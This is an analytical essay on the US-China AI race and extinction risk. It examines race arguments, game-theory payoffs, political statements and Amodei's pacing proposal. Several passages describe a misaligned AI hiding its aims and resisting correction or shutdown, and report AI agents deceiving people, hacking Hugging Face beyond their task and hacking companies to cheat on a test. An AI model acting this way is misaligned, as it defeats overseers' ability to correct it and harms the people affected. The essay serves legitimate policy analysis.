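# Extinction risk in arguments about the AI race

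## The race argument and the extinction warning

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can do a growing share of people's intellectual work, and several openly aim to build systems that would do nearly all of it better than people. Two arguments about such systems are now common in AI policy. The first is that a country or company should build them quickly because a rival will otherwise build them first. The second is that they could kill every human being, no matter who builds them. Anyone who takes both arguments seriously faces a problem, because building quickly to protect against a rival may also make the systems more dangerous.

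Most of the dispute concerns two levels of ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI systems already help engineers build their successors, and progress would accelerate if each generation were better than the last at making the next. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement and its possible result an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents, though they also report skeptics' point that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production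 before they change much. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have shortened considerably since then.

### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that one should develop AI fast because a rival will otherwise get there first. Inside the industry the rival is often another company. In American politics it is nearly always China, and the argument then has roughly these premises:

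1. Developers can build superintelligence, and soon enough to matter for policy today.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
3. If the United States does not get there first, China will.
4. Chinese dominance would be worse than whatever dangers come with hurrying.
5. Hurrying makes it appreciably more likely that the United States gets there first.

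The conclusion of the race argument is that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can. A Chinese strategist could make the same argument with the two countries' names swapped.

The premise about decisive advantage requires more than it seems to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the leap in military capability must be sudden, since a gradual one would give rivals time to build their own systems and keep up. Superintelligence must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because no one can dominate a state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. The argument gives a state reason to race only if its leaders are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. If China's leaders do not believe in the decisive advantage, it is unclear why they would race for it, and the premise about China loses its support.

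A milder position often goes by the same name. Someone may want American chips and models to stay ahead of Chinese ones, for ordinary commercial and military reasons, without believing that superintelligence is near or that the first to build it wins everything. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that this was still the dominant view in American politics, and they insist that it need not include a race to superintelligence. A general technological lead has some value, but it is hard to see how it could justify a serious chance of everyone's death. The stakes of winning are comparable to that risk only in the full argument, where the first to build superintelligence wins everything.

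### The extinction warning

Developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train the system on data and find out what it has learned largely by watching what it does. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and nobody has yet shown a method that works on systems more capable than the people checking them. If a company trained a superintelligence whose aims differed somewhat from those its developers had in mind, the system would have reason to resist correction, because gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any aim. It might well be able to hide this until resistance was likely to succeed. The outcome would be loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Even without hating humans, the system might then cause their extinction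 by putting the land, energy or air they depend on to other uses, or by removing them as a possible obstacle. This could happen without any engineer, general or government wanting harm, which distinguishes the warning from older fears about weapons in the wrong hands.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He thinks humans could lose control in two ways. In the slow one, offices, universities and governments hand over more and more of their work to machines, and people lose the abilities they no longer use, until they are too dependent to take the work back. In the fast one, powerful systems come to see humans as a threat and act against them.

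The slow route need not kill anyone, so extinction risk has to be distinguished from the risk of existential catastrophe. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. People in the field use "P(doom)" to mean their own probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, often without giving a date or saying which outcomes they count. A P(doom) of 20 per cent can therefore include outcomes in which people survive, although newspapers frequently report it as a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies.

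### Three claims and three replies

Critics and defenders of the race tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that racing makes AI more dangerous is about cause and effect. Race dynamics are the pressure that competition puts on developers or states to trade safety for speed. For example, a company that spends three extra months testing a model falls three months behind a company that does not. Rendall and colleagues fear a race to the bottom in safety practices and their regulation. In principle, one can test the claim by comparing how developers behave when competition is fierce and when it slackens.

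Some people claim that the race mindset is itself a danger. By this they mean the belief that AI development is a contest with one winner, together with the policies that follow from that belief. They need not think that a race is under way. The claim is strongest if there is no race, because a government that mistakenly believes in one can start it. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. The claim is hard to test because one would have to know what Beijing would do if Washington believed something else.

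The claim that the race excuses ignoring the danger is about justification. Those in the race make it, or their critics accuse them of making it. Measuring safety budgets could not settle it alone, because a person may accept that racing raises the risk and still think the risk is worth taking.

These claims can be accepted or rejected separately. A hawk may agree that competition weakens safety but see nothing wrong with the mindset, because the contest is real, and conclude that staying free means accepting the danger. A diplomat may think that competition has done little damage to safety so far and still regard talk of a single winner as reckless.

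Someone who favors racing can answer the extinction warning in three ways, which are clearer in symbols. Let *r* be the chance of existential catastrophe if their country races, and *s* the chance if it holds back.

The racer may reply that the warning is false, so that *r* and *s* are both close to zero. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist quoted in a report by Common Dreams, holds that superintelligence is not coming and that the people who control AI are the real danger. But the racer cannot adopt her view, because his reason for hurrying is the decisive advantage that superintelligence would bring. His argument works only if superintelligence is powerful enough to overturn the balance between nuclear states, yet reliably obeys whoever builds it.

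Or he may reply that the danger is real but losing is worse. Then *r* is larger than *s*, and he thinks the difference is worth accepting for a smaller chance of living under the rival. He then has to say how large the difference is and how bad losing would be, but most people who give this reply in public say neither.

Or he may say that the danger is real but nothing his country does will change it, because the rival would build the same system anyway. Then *r* equals *s*, however high both are, and the only choice left is which country builds the system.

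The replies show that P(doom) alone settles less than either side tends to assume. Someone who puts both *r* and *s* at 50 per cent can consistently race, while someone who puts *r* at 2 per cent and *s* at 0.2 per cent can consistently refuse. The choice depends on how much difference holding back would make, which depends heavily on what the rival would do in response.

### Two games

Game theorists have simple tools for that last question. Suppose two states each choose either to hold back or to race, without knowing the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. One would expect the two states to settle there, though the outcome may be bad for both. Each cell in the tables gives the American result first and the Chinese result second, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are only illustrations.

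The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Tucker introduced the game, Rapoport and Chammah formalised it in 1965, and the political scientist Robert Jervis later applied its logic to states that arm against each other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
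| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking them and no authority above states can enforce a bargain.

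The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, is a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but races if it expects the other to race.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each side now ranks joint restraint above racing alone. This produces two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides race and one in which both hold back. In either case, neither side gains by switching alone, so an agreement to hold back could last without an enforcer as long as each side can see that the other is keeping it. If we treat the payoffs as amounts and not just as a ranking, and *q* is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 1 + 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above one half. In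 the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation favours racing at every value of *q*, so better monitoring could help sustain an agreement here but not there.

The risk of extinction could turn the first table into the second. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma, that whenever either side races there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − *p*), against 3 for joint restraint, so restraint is the better response to restraint once *p* exceeds one quarter. Racing is still the better response to a racer, at 2(1 − *p*) against 1 − *p*, so the game becomes a trust dilemma. The one-quarter threshold depends on the made-up payoffs, and it falls if catastrophe counts as much worse than 0. If a second racer raises *p* enough, holding back becomes the better choice even when the rival races. That would be a case for unilateral restraint, which means slowing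 or stopping without a promise that rivals will do the same.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a contest for superintelligence between informed and rational states is a trust dilemma. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, calls the same contest a prisoner's dilemma in an essay that CBS News quotes in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. But he describes two countries that would both be safer with restraint and that speed up to avoid falling victim to each other, which fits either game. A government certain of its rival's restraint would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a trust dilemma.

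### How the two arguments met

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not give a probability, propose a remedy or mention a race. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of three competing laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page also includes Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua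 University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the concern was not only American. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show experts how many others shared them.

Over the next two years, US government bodies began to describe AI development as a race. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (*Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). It wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and a defence priority rating for what they needed. The commission defined AGI as something that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for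 outcompeting China, at a time when neither the new Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. On 23 July 2025 the administration released a plan titled "Winning the Race". In its preamble, which Carvao (2025) quoted the same day, Trump wrote of global competitors racing to exploit AI.

The official web page for the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with "America is in a race to achieve global dominance". Yet most of the measures it lists belong to the milder position: less regulation, more power stations and chip factories, and exports of American systems to allies. The list also includes research on controlling and evaluating AI systems, but it does not include superintelligence.

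The two arguments clashed publicly on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic, according to the AFP interview in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he also believed it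 was trying its best.

Little of this was new. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, lists earlier departures with similar messages, starting with Hinton's exit from Google in 2023, and says he does not know why this one drew some 170 million views. He suggests the reason may be a recent AI success on a famous mathematical problem, or an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked companies to cheat on a test. Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy", and leading Republicans in Congress responded to them by pointing to China.

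Beijing's position was more complicated than that answer implied. CBS News reported that Xi Jinping had warned in June of a loss of control, and Yi Zeng, one of the Chinese signatories of 2023, now wrote that the hidden danger of human extinction was growing by the day. But the Chinese government rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said it saw such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

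The dispute had sharpened by late November. Early that month METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before, and that extra computing power did not explain the change (The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, 2026). In response, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months. On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading while Coxon stood outside its headquarters with protesters who wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors. He told AFP that the problem was now political and no longer technical.

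Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, then wrote that humanity could lose control of a self-improving superintelligence and should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In responses collected by Common Dreams, members of Congress renewed their calls for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in a September bill. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. He proposed that companies stop training new frontier models at once and that the United States negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international.

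By early December, part of the argument had moved on to how to pace development in practice. According to *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, Amodei had published a second essay with five elements for legislation, and OpenAI had released figures on how well its successive models predict text, a possible measure of progress that companies could use to pace themselves. OpenAI had also agreed to let in outside evaluators in some form. Critics accused Anthropic of planning a handover of its own. In *AI #196*, thezvi called that charge too generous because he thought the company had no plan at all.

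## The case for racing despite the risk

People who argue for racing rarely rely on just one reply. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Donald Trump used all three in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called the danger a hoax, wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and noted that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social, Dropping Nine Posts* (2026) quotes the posts at length. Mixing the replies makes them harder to answer, because an opponent who rebuts the hoax claim still has to address China. But the replies depend on different premises, which the table sets out.

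| Reply | Premises about facts | Premises about values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Denial** | AI systems will not act against their owners. Existing law and AI-based defences can contain misuse. Slowing down would hand China the lead. | Prosperity and a Western-led order are worth pursuing hard. A danger that nobody can test deserves little weight. |
| **Losing is worse** | Superintelligence gives decisive power. An authoritarian rival could get it first. Hurrying preserves a lead, and the leader will spend some of that lead on safety. | Permanent dictatorship is bad enough to justify some added chance of extinction. One country may accept that chance on everyone's behalf. |
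| **Futility** | The rival will build the same system about as soon, whatever one's own country does. Restraint buys no useful time. | If the system is coming anyway, it is better that one's own country holds it. Taking part is acceptable if others would do the same thing. |

Only denial dismisses the risk. The other two replies are open to someone who accepts the extinction warning in full.

### Denial

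In the longest of the posts, Trump wrote that the idea of AI seizing the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he later suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He claimed that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the outcry arose only because the United States was leading. He expected AI to do more for economic development than oil, gold or the internet.

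Most of this is about the motives of the people giving the warnings, not whether they are right. His question about when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them even counts against him. Executives who ask for rules that could ruin them are speaking against their own interest, which usually makes a witness more believable.

In his most substantial argument for racing, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a sympathetic account, gives an example. In June the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic then cut off all its customers. So the government can stop an American company when it wants to. But the extinction warning concerns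 systems that their own developers cannot stop. Power over a developer helps only if the government uses it before such a system exists, which would mean slowing down.

Trump briefly addressed the harder case. In a 10 September interview, reported in El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, he said that there would always be some small mechanism for stopping a robot that people did not like. The two sides dispute whether that is true of superintelligence. He was also less absolute in conversation than in writing. *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026) reported that he was "not worried at all" about extinction but allowed that some regulation was possible.

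Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, had made a fuller case three years earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that billions of years of evolution have primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He also called the warning unscientific because those who give it offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

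He then questioned their motives, using a distinction that economists draw from the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, between "Baptists", who sincerely want restrictions, and "bootleggers", who profit from them. In AI, Andreessen thinks, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. This contradicts Trump, who thinks the same regulation would bankrupt those executives. Both men also have a financial interest in AI. Andreessen's firm profits if AI companies do, and The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reported that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 include millions of dollars of share purchases in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies working on AI. Andreessen grants that motives do not settle the matter and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

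The obvious objection to the toaster comparison is that a system need not be alive to pursue an aim. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it will take an undefended queen. ABC News mentions the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, one of a series of hacks in which AI agents showed that they could conspire to deceive people. Andreessen could reply that people had given those agents their task, so the fault lay in a badly designed tool. That may be a fair description of the July attack, but he would be giving up the claim that code cannot work against the people who own it. He would be left with a prediction that better tools will stay as easy to correct as today's, and he does not say what would falsify that prediction either.

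Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, found a different weakness. Andreessen describes AI tutors and assistants as infinitely patient and compassionate when he lists the benefits of AI, but describes the same systems as only code when he discusses the dangers.

The one domestic danger Andreessen takes seriously is that AI will help bad people do bad things. In the essay on the website of his firm, a16z, he answers that hacking, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that governments should use AI to prevent them. He calls a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all, because he thinks China's government wants to use AI to control people and intends to export that system. He concludes that the West should put AI into its economy as fast as it can. Guzman (2023) reported the essay's closing call to drive American and Western AI to "absolute global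 dominance".

Andreessen mostly avoids the contradiction of racing for a superintelligence he calls harmless, because the dominance he has in mind is largely commercial and political, and he expects ordinary software to deliver it. Trump's comparison of AI with oil and gold suggests a similar view. Denying the risk is then consistent with racing, and hardly anyone would object to the values involved if their factual claims were right. But neither man has given any reason to accept the danger if those claims are wrong.

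### Losing is worse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that superintelligence could end in catastrophe but argues that the United States must still win the race to build it. He gives his reasons in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, chiefly in "The Free World Must Prevail."

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. He says superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and about as many troops as the American-led coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to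 three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly.

He expects the advantage to defeat nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. The law professors Arbel and Tokson are less sure. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), they point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network and would be hard to disrupt with AI.

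Aschenbrenner then argues that a dictator with such power could rule permanently. Past dictatorships never lasted forever, partly because soldiers and police could turn against their rulers. Robotic forces that always obey would remove that danger, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. He says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to find and correct their mistakes, not simply because he thinks Western values are better. This gives even someone who is unsure about morality a reason to fear a permanent Chinese victory, but also a reason to fear an American president with an army of obedient robots. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, but he hopes that the American constitution would prevent this.

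The most original part of the argument is that a country with a long lead could "cash in" part of it for safety. Making superintelligence safe might require a developer to stop for six months at a critical point, or to move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. If a rival country continues at the same speed, a six-month stop reduces a 24-month lead to 18 months. With a two-month lead, the same stop leaves the country four months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks that no government would accept that, so a country in a close race would rush through the most dangerous stage.

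If he is right, racing need not mean sacrificing safety for freedom. Moving fast early would allow more caution later. The chance of catastrophe if the United States races, *r*, could even be lower than the chance if it holds back, *s*, because holding back would produce a close race or leave superintelligence to a less careful rival. Once an American victory was certain, he would have the United States offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on who may have the technology.

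The leader might not use its lead for safety, because the lead looks small. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, said that most technology leaders put the American lead at about six months. Trump estimated about a year, according to Mills. Aschenbrenner's own example of a safety delay would use up half of Trump's figure and all of Cruz's. A government also can't measure its lead exactly. If intelligence agencies put it somewhere between three months and a year, cautious officials will plan for three months and feel that they are in a close race even if they are not.

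Arbel and Tokson doubt that speed lengthens a lead, because rivals copy whatever the leader shows to be possible. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has documented what it calls industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms.

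Aschenbrenner has a good answer to part of this. He had already warned that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their key methods or finished systems. He would lock the laboratories down, which would lengthen the lead without making anyone build faster. Arbel and Tokson themselves note that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, though they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. But guarding the lead better would not commit the leader to using it. Aschenbrenner gives no rule for when the leader must stop or who would decide, and he relies on those in charge to see the danger and act on it.

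Sam Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and Amodei's pacing proposal would use part of the lead much as Aschenbrenner imagined. American officials have mostly favoured speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to adopt more AI and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He was talking about military systems, not superintelligence, but he was weighing the same kind of trade-off.

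The 2025 AI Action Plan makes less dramatic claims than Aschenbrenner about what victory would bring. In the passages that Arbel and Tokson quote, the White House expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. Vice President JD Vance came closer to Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes when he worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

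Cruz gave the most quoted version when he said that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", as CBS News reported. In the fuller interview in El Destape, he said that the Chinese were setting no safety limits, and that if Washington shut down its own industry, China would catch up in six months, pull far ahead and leave Americans without the tools to defend themselves. He also called for a balance. In June, he said on his podcast that the winner's values would "suffuse AI". He admitted that technology companies had behaved badly almost from the beginning, but said he would rather deal with their excesses than with a communist government, according to Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026).

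Cruz's preference for American robots over Chinese ones makes sense if the robots obey orders, because it matters a great deal who gives them. So he has a reasonable argument about war and surveillance. But if nobody can control a system, where it was built makes no difference to the people it kills, so his argument applies to loss of control only if American developers are much more likely than Chinese ones to keep control of their systems. His remark about Chinese safety limits suggests that he believes they are, though six months of extra haste would presumably reduce that advantage.

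Mike Nellis, a Democratic strategist who founded and sold an AI company, answered more bluntly in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026) that perhaps nobody should build killer robots. But he also thinks nobody can un-invent AI, and in practice he wants a framework of rules. Cruz wants a balance, so the two disagree less about robots than about how much such rules would reduce the American lead.

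Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. He said on 13 September that rushing regulation into law would lose the race to China, "and that is a threat to every single American", CBS News reported. The same could be said of extinction, so the size of the two threats matters, but Johnson did not compare them. Arbel and Tokson reply that governments regulate medicines, chemicals and cars without giving up on leading in them. Johnson could answer that second place in cars is tolerable, but he would then need an argument like Aschenbrenner's to show why second place in AI is not.

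Aschenbrenner also gives no probability for catastrophe in an American race or for tyranny after a Chinese victory. He admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He is therefore weighing one uncertain disaster against another. He also leaves out most of the people who would bear the risk, such as Brazilians and Nigerians, who would die in an extinction too but have no say in American policy.

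### Futility

Andreessen denies the risk but also makes a version of this argument. "AI is like air", he wrote on the a16z website. He argues that AI, unlike scarce plutonium, is mathematics and code, and that anyone can learn to build it from free courses and open-source software. Stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer, and he thinks such oppression would leave no society worth protecting.

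It is hard to see how any country could dominate AI if it is like air, as Andreessen describes it. He might say that he means dominance in the products people use, not sole possession of the technology. His description fits small models better than the largest ones. Aschenbrenner expected the biggest training projects to need a trillion dollars of equipment and 100 gigawatts of electricity, so few organisations could build one and none could easily hide it.

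Republicans in Congress usually make a narrower claim, that China will keep developing frontier AI even if the United States holds back. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky scoffed at the idea that the United States could limit its own frontier AI and expect China to do the same, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. On this view, American restraint would not change the odds of catastrophe.

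The claim that American restraint would make no difference is hard to establish, because even a delay could matter. By Cruz's figures, if the United States shut down its AI development, China would need six months to reach the present American level. The most advanced AI in the world would not improve during that time, which is as long as the pause Aschenbrenner thought might be needed for safety. Anyone who says restraint is futile therefore has to show that researchers could do nothing useful with those six months, or that handing the lead to a less careful developer would cancel the benefit. Cruz would choose the second argument, but he would then be claiming that restraint makes things worse rather than that it makes no difference.

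Representative Greg Casar thinks the delay would be longer. He argued at a Politico event that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so pausing the most advanced American work also slows China down. Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts gives his argument some support. But Arbel and Tokson note that Chinese laboratories, under pressure to use computing power efficiently, can also innovate on their own. An American pause would probably slow them but not stop them. Casar seems to accept this, since he wants to pair the pause with a treaty that each side could verify and enforce.

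Guthrie's side doubts that such a treaty is possible. Bernie Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached a nuclear arms agreement in the 1980s despite their differences, as Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reported. Aschenbrenner had already addressed this comparison in a note to his chapter in Situational Awareness. Those agreements left each side with thousands of weapons, he wrote, so neither could overpower the other by cheating. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like abolishing nuclear weapons, because a small secret programme could then be enough to overpower the other side. This is a serious objection to Sanders's example, but it is a different argument from Andreessen's. Aschenbrenner expects restraint to fail because each side could gain by cheating, which might not be true if each could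 catch the other early enough.

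## The case for slowing down while staying ahead

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a long lead first, then use part of it for safety at a critical moment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that moment has come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he accepts that AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. He concludes that American companies should slow down, but not so much that China overtakes them.

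### What Amodei proposes

Two developments in the summer of 2026 changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

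Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei doesn't say exactly how long the slowdown should last, but he believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to advance alignment.

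His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises during training as well as before release. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law may forbid competitors to make such agreements, so this step needs the government's help.
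3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. An op-ed in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes four levels of ambition for China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Without an agreement with China, its progress limits how far the democracies can slow down. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, calls this the "China clause" in *The Race to What?* (2026). According to the passage he quotes, Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wants the United States to protect and widen its lead even as it slows down. He supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment,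 better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He repeated most of this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed laws including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the terms used earlier, he thinks *r*, the chance of catastrophe if a country races, depends mostly on how carefully its companies build AI.

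### What the other companies endorsed

The idea of pacing AI development predates Amodei's plan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had signed a "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July, and that Altman had said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. In September, Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judges that neither man endorsed the full plan. Altman's only specific promise was to admit evaluators, who can report that a company is moving too fast but can't slow it down.

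Hassabis also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In July, Hassabis himself proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Such tests could delay a product without slowing the training of the next model. So the four executives agreed that the pace was a problem, but only Amodei had proposed a plan to limit it across the industry.

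### How far a lead can stretch

To see the arithmetic behind the China clause, suppose American companies lead by *m* months and then work at a fraction *f* of their normal speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* months each month, so it lasts *m*/(1 − *f*) months. A seven-month lead lasts seven months if the American companies stop completely and fourteen if they work at half speed. In both cases they end up seven months behind where they would have been. A lead of *m* months therefore allows at most *m* months of extra safety work, however the companies spread out the slowdown. Spreading it out does let safety researchers study newer models along the way.

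ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most useful estimate of *m*. It starts from a finding by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead. It also estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American ones.

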